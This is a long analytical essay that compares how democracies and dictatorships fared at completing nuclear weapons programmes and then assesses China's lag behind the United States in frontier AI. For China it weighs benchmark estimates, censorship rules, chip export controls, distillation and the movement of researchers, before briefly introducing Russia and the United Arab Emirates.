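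| Start | Country | Government at the start | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | United States | Democracy | Finished | 3 |
| 1945 | Soviet Union | Personalist dictatorship | Finished | 4 |
| 1946 | Britain | Democracy | Finished | 6 |
| 1954 | France | Democracy | Finished | 6 |
| 1955 | China | Personalist dictatorship | Finished | 9 |
| 1958 | Israel | Democracy | Finished | 15 |
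| 1964 | India | Democracy | Finished | 10 |
| 1970 | Libya | Personalist dictatorship | Stopped | 33 |
| 1970 | South Korea | Dictatorship | Stopped | 8 |
| 1972 | Pakistan | Hard to classify | Finished | 18 |
| 1974 | South Africa | Hard to classify | Finished | 5 |
| 1974 | Yugoslavia | Dictatorship | Stopped | 13 |
| 1978 | Brazil | Military dictatorship | Stopped | 12 |
| 1980 | North Korea | Personalist dictatorship | Finished | 29 |
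| 1982 | Iraq | Personalist dictatorship | Stopped | 9 |
| 1985 | Iran | Dictatorship, not personalist | Unfinished | 26 so far |
| 2001 | Syria | Personalist dictatorship | Stopped | 6 |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and those took about 17 years on average.

Bomb projects became slower even as knowledge of how to build a bomb spread. Most experts had expected them to become faster. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even countries with little industry would find a bomb easy to build. As late as 2009, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, wrote that the knowledge had spread and that any well-industrialised society with enough money and determination could build a bomb in less than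 three years.

Hymans attributes the slowdown to weak institutions, which he argues were more common among states seeking the bomb after 1970 and caused more of the projects to go badly.

### Problems with the list

Hymans warns that every list of this kind is unreliable, because governments hide their projects and scholars disagree about what counts as one. He dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers its 2006 test a failure. On the updated list that Way and Weeks used, North Korea took 26 years, Pakistan 15, Israel 11 and India 24. Using that list's dates, the average is about nine years for projects begun before 1970 and about 15 for later ones, which is still a slowdown but a good deal smaller.

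The perfect record before 1970 also depends on which projects scholars include. The updated list adds efforts by Australia, Egypt and Taiwan that began in the 1960s and produced no bomb. Jo and Gartzke add a Swedish programme that lasted from 1946 to 1969. On either list, seven of the nine or ten early projects succeeded, still a far better record than that of later projects.

Australia and Sweden were democracies, so it is not quite safe to say that democracies always finish their bomb projects. When a project comes to nothing, scholars may decide that the government was only exploring the option. Singh and Way seem to have done this with Yugoslavia. If scholars do this more often for democracies, because democratic governments drop such projects quietly and early, democracies' success rate will look higher than it was.

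### Democracies and dictatorships

On Hymans's list, all five democracies finished. Of the ten dictatorships, three finished, six stopped and Iran's project remained open.

The other two countries are hard to classify. South Africa held competitive elections, but only its white minority could vote for the government. Pakistan's project began in 1972 under Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who had won many votes in a free election but took office under martial law, and the army ruled for much of the project. South Korea's classification is also arguable, because its ruler, Park Chung Hee, faced a contested election in 1971 but abolished such elections the next year.

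If the type of regime made no difference, the five democracies would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of all being among the successes. That looks like good evidence that dictatorships are worse at finishing. But it depends almost entirely on when the projects began:

| | Began before 1970 | Began in 1970 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 5 of 5 finished | None began |
| Dictatorships | 2 of 2 finished | 1 of 7 finished, with Iran open |
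| South Africa and Pakistan | None began | 2 of 2 finished |

Before 1970 the dictatorships did as well as the democracies and were slightly faster, taking an average of six and a half years compared with eight. No clear democracy on the list started a project after 1970, so nobody can tell from these cases whether the later dictatorships failed because they were dictatorships or because building a bomb had become harder for everyone.

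South Africa and Pakistan, the two countries that are hard to classify, do not settle the question. South Africa finished in five years, about as fast as the early projects, even though many countries had restricted trade with it. That suggests a capable state could still build a bomb quickly after 1970. Pakistan took much longer, even though it had skilled scientists and stolen European designs for enrichment machines.

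### Iran since 2012

Iran's project is the only one on the list that was unresolved when Hymans published his book. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organised work on weapons in 2003, though it kept building enrichment plants. A 2015 agreement with six major powers limited those plants in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually broke the limits.

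By June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the purity a weapon needs, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That month Israel and then the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. Iran had still not tested a bomb, 40 years after the date Hymans uses for the start of its project.

If Iran's dedicated effort ended in 2003, it lasted 18 years, and dictatorships finished three of their ten projects. If the effort continued, it is the longest on the list. Neither version is good evidence that Iran couldn't build the bomb. A country that can enrich uranium to 60 per cent has done most of the work of reaching weapons grade, and American intelligence agencies said for years that Iran's leaders had not decided to take the last steps.

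### Starting and finishing together

Suppose 100 personalist regimes and 100 other regimes rule for the same number of years. The other regimes start four bomb projects, and the personalist regimes start 2.5 times as many, or ten. If all four of the other regimes' projects succeed, the personalist regimes will produce fewer bombs only if fewer than four of their ten projects succeed.

The same rule applies whatever the success rate of other regimes. If personalist regimes start bomb projects 2.5 times as often as other regimes, but each project is only 40 per cent as likely to succeed, the two differences cancel out. If they start projects 3.2 times as often, the top of Way and Weeks's range of estimates, the differences cancel out at about 31 per cent.

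Six of the dictatorships on Hymans's list were clearly personalist by the standards of Way and Weeks. Tito and Park each dominated his own regime, so their projects could go in either group. Leaving Iran out because its project was unresolved, the results are:

| How Yugoslavia and South Korea count | Personalist regimes | All others | Personalist success rate as a share of the others' |
|---|---|---|---|
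| As personalist | 3 of 8 finished | 7 of 8 finished | 43% |
| As not personalist | 3 of 6 finished | 7 of 10 finished | 71% |

Both figures are above 40 per cent. If personalist regimes do start bomb projects at 2.5 times the rate of other regimes, they would produce about 1.1 to 1.8 times as many bombs over the same number of years. Their greater interest in the bomb would outweigh their lower success rate.

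The result would change if a single project had ended differently. If North Korea had failed, the figure in the upper row would fall to 29 per cent, and personalist regimes would produce fewer bombs than others. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait and Iraq had finished a bomb in the mid-1990s, as Braut-Hegghammer thinks likely, the figure would rise to 57 per cent. The rate at which personalist regimes start projects is even less certain, because its margin of error includes the possibility that they start no more often than others.

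The calculation gives a different answer for dictatorships in general. Early studies found that dictatorships start bomb projects about as often as democracies do. If dictatorships finish only three of every nine projects, while democracies finish all of theirs, as in the five democratic cases, dictatorships would produce a third as many bombs over the same number of years. This is the best statistical case for the view that dictatorship holds back nuclear weapons, but it compares projects from very different periods.

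### The quality of institutions

Hymans thinks rule-bound institutions matter more than elections, so he would not sort the projects by elections. He compared how quickly each project succeeded with an index of government capacity, which rates how well a state's administration works. His book reported a correlation of 0.77, but he corrected this to −0.57 in a footnote to his reply in the roundtable of McAllister and colleagues.

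The minus sign means that projects tended to take fewer years where government capacity was higher. The link is moderate, and capacity accounts for about a third of the variation in how long projects took. Hymans says the link is still strongly significant, but he calls the index very crude.

In the same roundtable, Fuhrmann listed ten states with low scores on the index. Four of them (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea) finished their projects, five stopped, and the outcome of Iran's was still open. Of the other seven states, all but South Korea finished. Hymans would move India to the stronger group, and Fuhrmann would move the Soviet Union to the weaker one. With or without either change, the weaker states finished half the time or less, and the stronger ones more than 80 per cent of the time.

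This is better evidence for Hymans's theory than for the claim about dictatorship, since the weak group includes India and, in most versions, the strong group includes the Soviet Union. But timing complicates this comparison too, because only two states in the strong group began after 1970, and one of them stopped.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The break in the record around 1970 coincides with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force that year. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and they accept international inspections of their nuclear material.

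No country on Hymans's list completed its first bomb while it belonged to the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. South Africa and Pakistan were outside the treaty when they built theirs, and North Korea left three years before its first test. Libya, Iraq, Yugoslavia, South Korea and Syria were all members when they stopped.

The treaty could have slowed these projects by forcing governments to hide them and buy equipment in secret. Iraq, for instance, would have alerted inspectors if it had openly used its reactor fuel for a bomb. After India's test in 1974, countries that sold nuclear technology also agreed on tighter export rules, which made equipment harder to get even for states outside the treaty.

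Treaty membership is weaker evidence than it seems, because states determined to have a bomb are also more likely to stay out or leave. Export rules cannot easily explain why South Africa took five years to build a bomb and Pakistan took 18. Hymans accepts that the treaty is a useful part of the explanation but thinks it is not enough.

The treaty may also explain why most of the later projects were in dictatorships. Research by Steven Miller and Scott Sagan, which Way and Weeks cite, found that democracies comply with the treaty more reliably. If so, capable democracies such as Japan and West Germany dropped out, and the states that still tried were, on average, less able to succeed. That would be part of the reason the success rate of dictatorships looks bad.

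### Air strikes and allies

Of the six dictatorships that stopped, several stopped mainly because of foreign governments. An American-led war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's project. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 before it could start operating. Hymans is cautious about saying that Syria gave up, but it has not built a bomb.

South Korea depended on American troops for its defence. When the United States learned in the 1970s that South Korea was trying to build a bomb, it threatened to withdraw support and pressed France not to sell South Korea a plant for extracting plutonium. France cancelled the sale. Because this pressure came while South Korea's industry was growing quickly, the project is weak evidence about whether a dictatorship could have finished a bomb.

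If we leave out these three countries, dictatorships finished three of six projects, not counting Iran's, which is still unresolved. The other three, in Libya, Yugoslavia and Brazil, failed. Brazil's dictatorship ended in 1985, and in 1990 an elected president closed a secret nuclear test site, after relations with Argentina had improved. Brazil had been making progress in enrichment, so its case is better evidence that a democracy can end a bomb project than that a dictatorship can't complete one.

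Foreign intervention should carry some weight in judging these regimes. A slow project gives other countries more time to discover and stop it. Personalist dictators also tend to have more conflicts and fewer allies, which may make an attack more likely. A democracy under the same threat might have finished sooner or found an ally to protect it. These are real handicaps, but they are different from being unable to do the science.

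### Money, experience and determination

Poverty does not explain the record well. China, Pakistan and North Korea all succeeded while poor, and Libya failed despite its oil money. Way and Weeks also found no reliable link between income per person and whether a country pursued the bomb.

Experience with nuclear technology does not explain the slowdown either. According to Hymans, most of the states that began after 1970 had already run at least a research reactor, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had almost no experience when they started. The choice between uranium and plutonium also does not explain it, because most states tried both, and the Manhattan Project completed both routes at almost the same time.

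In the roundtable of McAllister and colleagues, Fuhrmann argued that Hymans underrates a leader's determination, and gave the example of the American project, which he said was so fast because the country was fighting an enormous war. Hymans pointed to France, India and Israel, where officials and scientists kept the work going despite their leaders' doubts. He also said he had largely allowed for determination by studying only dedicated projects and excluding states that merely explored the option.

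That does not fully answer Fuhrmann. Gaddafi and Stalin both ordered dedicated projects, but they differed in how much they wanted the bomb and how much they gave up for it. Determination is hard to test, though, because its usual signs, spending and persistence, also depend on how well a project is going.

### Foreign help

Scholars also disagree about whether foreign nuclear assistance speeds up a project. Kroenig argues that sensitive help, such as a bomb design or an enrichment plant, makes a state more likely to get nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann goes further in *Atomic Assistance* (2012), arguing that even peaceful help, such as a research reactor or training, encourages states to seek the bomb, particularly when they face military threats.

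Hymans thinks foreign help benefits well-run projects most and may even harm badly run ones. His main example is Yugoslavia, which received training and research equipment from other countries and through Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Yugoslav scientists used their foreign contacts to find work abroad. When Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, the project lacked the people it needed.

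In the roundtable of McAllister and colleagues, Kampani objected that this was a case of scientists emigrating and had little to do with how Tito's state worked. He added that they may have left for better pay rather than out of frustration with their work at home. Fuhrmann doubted that the Yugoslav experience was common. To show that it was, he said, Hymans would need evidence that foreign help had driven scientists abroad in most states with weak institutions, or that such states did better with less help. India clearly gained from foreign help, and Fuhrmann thought Iraq, Libya and Syria would have had a better chance with more trained people.

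Hymans replied that Fuhrmann had exaggerated his position, since he had never claimed that help always harms such states. He also cited "Stop Helping Me" (2013), a chapter in which the political scientist Alexander Montgomery compared many cases. Montgomery built a measure of neo-patrimonial rule from a standard dataset on political institutions. According to Hymans, Montgomery's results support him over Fuhrmann.

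Fuhrmann and Montgomery disagree partly because Fuhrmann mainly explains why states seek the bomb, while Montgomery mainly explains how well they complete it. A research reactor could lead a dictator to start a project that his state is too badly run to finish. The contrast between China and Libya suggests that help is most useful to a dictatorship that already has competent engineers and keeps them at work.

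## Advanced AI in China

China has come closer to the frontier of AI than any other dictatorship. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 came from the United States, and that the best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but it had only one invention to match, while the AI frontier that China is trying to reach advances every few months.

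A few companies make the leading Chinese models. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 for its R1 model, which rivalled the best American ones on some tests. Alibaba, the online retailer, makes the Qwen models; Moonshot makes Kimi; and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) makes GLM. Their main American rivals are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### How far behind China is

Epoch combines the results of many tests, or benchmarks, into one score for each model, such as 150 points for OpenAI's GPT-5. It measures China's lag on a given day as the time since an American model first scored higher than the best Chinese model available that day. Between 2023 and 2025 the lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, by then 14 months old.

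The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro had appeared to match American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference came from tests whose questions DeepSeek was unlikely to have seen. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 96. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

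A lag of many months can show up as only a small difference in scores. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent in October. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent and V4 Pro scored 96, but both scores were so close to the maximum that the test could show little difference between the models.

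The gap may have widened in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in November, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. It suggests the lag could reach nine months. Part of the difference comes from new tests in the index, on which Chinese models do worse. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published in December, still puts the lag at six and a half months.

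All these figures are based on model release dates. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. An American lead of six to nine months is a reasonable summary of the evidence for late 2026.

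### The open-weight lag and the national lag

People often quote a smaller lag of four months. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by that much on average since January. The difference was 8 points on Epoch's index. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead exceeded the margin of error. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

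This estimate measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones, not how far China lagged behind the United States. The two lags were similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models had been open-weight and the leading American ones closed. But OpenAI and Google have also published open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen 4. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the open-weight lag would grow even if China were catching up. An excellent American open-weight model would shrink it without any progress in China.

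In the spring of 2026, the distinction made little difference. The best Chinese model in Epoch's table was Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 151.6 points, followed by a closed Qwen model with 150.2. The best American model had 159.4.

The method of counting mattered more. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which was eight months old. The first American model to clearly beat Kimi's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Kimi was therefore five months behind by Epoch's rule, but eight months behind if compared with GPT-5, its nearest American equivalent.

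Researchers have also measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking, where a dangerous ability could spread quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company's network, it matched a model almost seven months old. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

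That month Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios ran an article headlined *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article itself made the more careful claim that a model close to the frontier and 40 per cent cheaper could upset the market without being the best. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers then found K3 to be the best open-weight model at offensive hacking, but a long way behind the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing its research, gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, as of October.

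| Estimate | Date | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Chinese and American, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
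| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Chinese and American, general ability | 6.5 months |

The open-weight figures for general ability may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found a gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, probably because developers tune their models to well-known tests. But private tests often use Chinese models hosted by outside companies, which may not run them properly, and this would exaggerate the gap.

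### Censorship and registration

China's main rules on AI systems that produce text and images took effect in August 2023. They forbid content that threatens the party's rule and require services to uphold "core socialist values". Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must carry out a security assessment and register the model with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to check the model's answers to at least 2,000 questions. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones.

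The rules delayed products at first. The regulator approved the first chatbots for general release at the end of August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Approval later became routine, and by March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. The rules exempt research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and test a new model before the censors become involved.

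Censorship seems to do little harm to a model's ability to reason. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. It reported that the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning barely changed. Perplexity ran this test itself, and the result doesn't show whether R1 would have been better if DeepSeek had not had to worry about politics. But models learn to write software and prove theorems mostly from material that censors would not object to.

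The party has more reason to fear the answers a chatbot gives millions of people than what a model can do in a laboratory. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs think autocrats fear a free press most, and a chatbot that discusses politics freely is close to one. A weapon or a program that finds software flaws doesn't pose this risk to the ruler, and the content rules hardly affect it.

The rules on human-like AI services that took effect in July 2026 also concern the public. They cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and form emotional ties with users. The draft, published in December 2025, required companies to remind people to take a break after two hours, step in when someone seemed dependent, and have a human take over if a user threatened suicide. It also repeated the usual political restrictions. As the rules approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance, the owner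 of TikTok, and Alibaba would disable custom human-like characters. The rules hurt a popular product, but they have almost no bearing on frontier research. California has imposed some similar duties on companion chatbots since January 2026.

### The campaign against technology companies

The party did more damage when it attacked the companies themselves. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group, a payments company founded by Alibaba's Jack Ma, from selling about $37 billion of shares, less than two weeks after Ma criticised them in a speech. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021. They also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and stopped approving new video games for months. By 2022 Chinese technology companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

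The campaign was easing when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so China's companies began competing with nervous investors and less money. Kyle Chan, a scholar of Chinese industrial policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that limited capital and American export controls were holding back Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. But rising interest rates also lowered technology share prices around the world in 2022, and American rules discouraged investment in China. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say how many months the campaign delayed Chinese companies.

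A government answerable to voters can also fine technology companies, as the European Union often has. China differed in how quickly officials could cancel a share sale or abolish an industry's profits, with no court or parliament to restrain them. Investors who saw this would reasonably want a higher return before putting money into another company like Alibaba. The party has since tried to reassure business. In February 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, held a public meeting with entrepreneurs including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

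Success also brought restrictions on travel. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In March The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to its parent company. No one has measured the harm these limits have done. AI researchers can read most new work online, so they probably lose less by staying at home than a nuclear physicist did in the 1950s. The limits may do more harm to recruitment, since a Chinese researcher in California has to consider that they might not be allowed to leave again if they go home.

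### State money and planning

China's government has openly promoted AI since 2017, when it published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. Chan notes that this plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government services. In January 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund worth about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). State funding helps start-ups that private investors avoid, and government customers give them a market.

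The planners did not choose most of the companies that now lead. In 2017 the science ministry named a "national team" for AI. It assigned self-driving cars to the search company Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. The facial recognition company SenseTime joined in 2018. Of the five, only Alibaba makes one of the leading models named above, and the ministry had picked it for a different task. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were founded later.

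Planners have also wasted money. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that local governments had rushed to build AI data centres and that, according to Chinese media, up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was idle. Many of the owners had no experience running data centres and had built them where electricity was cheap but customers were far away. Companies in democracies overbuild too, but they risk their own investors' money, while a local official in China could win promotion by completing a project.

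Electricity is a more convincing advantage. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and the state can build power lines without the long disputes that delay American ones. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that this matters much at present. Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's electricity, and extra power is little use to an AI company that cannot get chips. Plentiful electricity does let Chinese companies run less efficient chips, which need more power for the same work. If China learned to make enough good chips, electricity could become a much larger advantage.

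### Facial recognition and government data

The best evidence that authoritarian rule can help AI comes from facial recognition. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and co-authors collected records of almost three million Chinese government contracts, mostly from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts with several thousand facial recognition companies and the software each had registered.

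In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked whether government data made these companies more inventive. A company that works for the police can train its software on surveillance video. The economists compared companies that won contracts with police forces that had many cameras and companies that won contracts with forces that had few. The companies with access to more video went on to develop substantially more software for private customers, which suggests that the data itself helped them, beyond any money and prestige the contracts brought.

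*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Andrew Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, connected this industry to political control. The economists used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, because people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies released about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a contract than before it, and became more likely to export.

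According to these findings, a dictator does not always have to choose between control and innovation. In this industry, the party's fear of its own people led it to create a market and supply the data. The studies have ordinary weaknesses. The number of programs a company registers is a poor measure of their quality, and officials may have chosen companies that were about to grow anyway, though the economists looked for signs of this before the contracts began. The studies also did not include a democracy for comparison, so they cannot show that China's system did better than another country's would have.

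Their main limit now is that facial recognition is no longer the leading area of AI. A company developing facial recognition needs millions of pictures of faces, and the police have them. A language model learns first from text, and Chinese and American companies use much the same text from the internet. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and that large Chinese platforms block outsiders from copying their content. The next stage of training needs specialised material, such as difficult programming tasks with checkable answers, and street cameras are of little help with it. By one estimate she cites, this stage grew from about 5 per cent of the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026.

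The state could still help by supplying medical records, factory data or military information, and a party that wants to monitor people's writing has an obvious use for language models. But Beraja and his colleagues studied facial recognition, and nobody has shown the same effect for language models.

### Chip controls

A shortage of chips is the strongest alternative to any explanation based on dictatorship. In October 2022 the United States banned companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia, and it has since changed the rules several times. Chinese companies have obtained such chips by smuggling them or by renting time on them in other countries.

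ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks that Chinese companies make up half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The remaining six and a half months is almost exactly the lag that Epoch observes.

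Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Recovering six and a half months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or four times the compute. This is compatible with Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), in which Anson Ho used other evidence to guess that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

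If these estimates are right, the chip shortage explains the whole gap, and censorship and political fear explain none of it. But the evidence on distillation is thin, and the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest slowdown from party rule. If Chinese companies really recovered nine months by borrowing from American ones, the chip shortage would leave them only four months behind, and something else would have to account for the other two and a half months of the gap. ChinaTalk puts the recovery at somewhat more than six and a half months, because Chinese companies also buy training material more cheaply once it is a few months old and pick up research ideas from abroad.

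According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, including 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models by Alibaba. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny depending on distillation. Soviet scientists similarly relied on a stolen American design, but Chinese companies have to keep borrowing because each new American model makes the previous one less useful. China's position is therefore better evidence that a dictatorship can follow closely than that it could lead.

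Chinese developers say that limited access to advanced chips is holding them back. Liang told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tang Jie, one of Zhipu's leaders, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. Chinese executives have an obvious reason to blame the American government instead of their own, but American companies agree with them. Anthropic calls the chip controls incredibly successful, though it has an interest in keeping its Chinese rivals short of chips.

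Chinese chips are not yet a good substitute for Western ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming processor will do 2 quadrillion simple calculations a second, while Nvidia's newest does up to 50 quadrillion. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for several years.

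Chip controls do not fully explain China's lag. The lag was longest in the spring of 2024, when many Chinese companies still had chips bought before the rules became strict, and it shrank while the rules tightened. The early lag was probably due more to a late start, since OpenAI had been building large language models for years before ChatGPT.

Party rule may also contribute to China's shortage of chips. The United States restricts chip sales because it fears what the Chinese state and army would do with them. It might have worried less about a democratic China, though it could still have wanted to hold back such a large rival. The Chinese government has at times made the shortage worse. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The instruction was meant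 to help Chinese chipmakers, but it hurt the AI companies that needed the chips.

Apart from Google DeepMind, which is partly British, no company in a democracy other than the United States has kept up with the best Chinese companies, although most of these democracies could buy Nvidia's chips freely. In Epoch's 2025 data, Medium 3, released in May by the French company Mistral, scored about 135, while DeepSeek's R1 had scored about 139 four months earlier. The United States, which leads the field, is a democracy, but it also has the most capital, the most chips and a long record of attracting scientists from abroad, and one country is not enough evidence to tell which of these advantages matters most.

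### Where the researchers trained and where they work

China trains more of the world's best AI researchers than any other country. MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied China, looked at the researchers who wrote the top fifth of papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. 80,000 Hours puts China's share at more than half by late 2026. China teaches mathematics and computer science very well to a very large number of people, even though autocrats supposedly fear higher education.

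Many of these graduates leave, but more now stay. By MacroPolo's count, 28 per cent of the top researchers worked in China in 2022, up from 11 per cent in 2019, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Few who settle in the United States return. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. People of Chinese origin made up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States that year.

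DeepSeek relied mainly on researchers trained in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time in the United States. By contrast, nearly all the leading scientists behind China's first bomb had trained abroad.

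Pay and access to chips explain much of why researchers go to America. Epoch's Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for prices, researchers at the American companies still earn about twice as much. Qian puts Chinese pay at only about an eighth of the American level. She also says that researchers in China have less freedom to try new ideas because they have too little compute. Some people must also prefer a country where they can speak freely, but there is no good estimate of how many leave for that reason. Emigration is a smaller loss for China than it was for Nazi Germany, because China keeps producing new graduates and can do without many of them.

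### Private companies under party rule

Companies developed DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi without orders from any ministry. Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the American export ban. Alibaba developed Qwen as a commercial product, and private investors, including Alibaba, backed Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi. Researchers at these companies apply for their jobs and can leave for a rival, unlike the physicists whom Mao's government ordered to work on nuclear weapons.

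The companies also had much of the independence that Hymans thinks scientists need. Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek did not assign work from above, and that anyone with a promising idea could use the company's chips without asking for approval. He said China's real gap with the United States was in originality, and that China could not keep imitating forever. DeepSeek has produced original methods that laboratories elsewhere have adopted, including GRPO, which reduces the computing power needed to train a model by trial and error.

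This counts against the view that a dictatorship always frightens its scientists into mediocrity. A ruler can permit free inquiry in an office in Hangzhou while forbidding it in a newspaper, at least in a field that does not threaten him. But it gives little support to the opposite view, that dictators succeed by concentrating money and people in one large project. China's closest equivalent in AI is its effort to make advanced chips. In 2024 the state created its third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), but China is still further behind in chips than in any other part of AI. Chips are also the hardest part, though, and the United States and its allies have refused to sell China the best machines for making them.

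DeepSeek's independence may not last, because a successful company attracts the state's attention. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the authorities encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing even with a team of Huawei engineers in the office, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and missed its planned release date. Hussein Kamel's technical orders did similar harm to Iraq's enrichment teams, although nobody at DeepSeek seems to have had reason to fear prison. By November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek was again moving its software to Huawei chips. It now had a commercial reason, since American rules had made Nvidia chips harder to get.

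## Advanced AI in Russia and the United Arab Emirates

China has so many people and so much industry that it is a poor guide to what other dictatorships can do in AI. Russia has about 145 million people, and no party or parliament can check its ruler, Vladimir Putin. The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies with about 11 million residents, roughly 90% of them foreign citizens.

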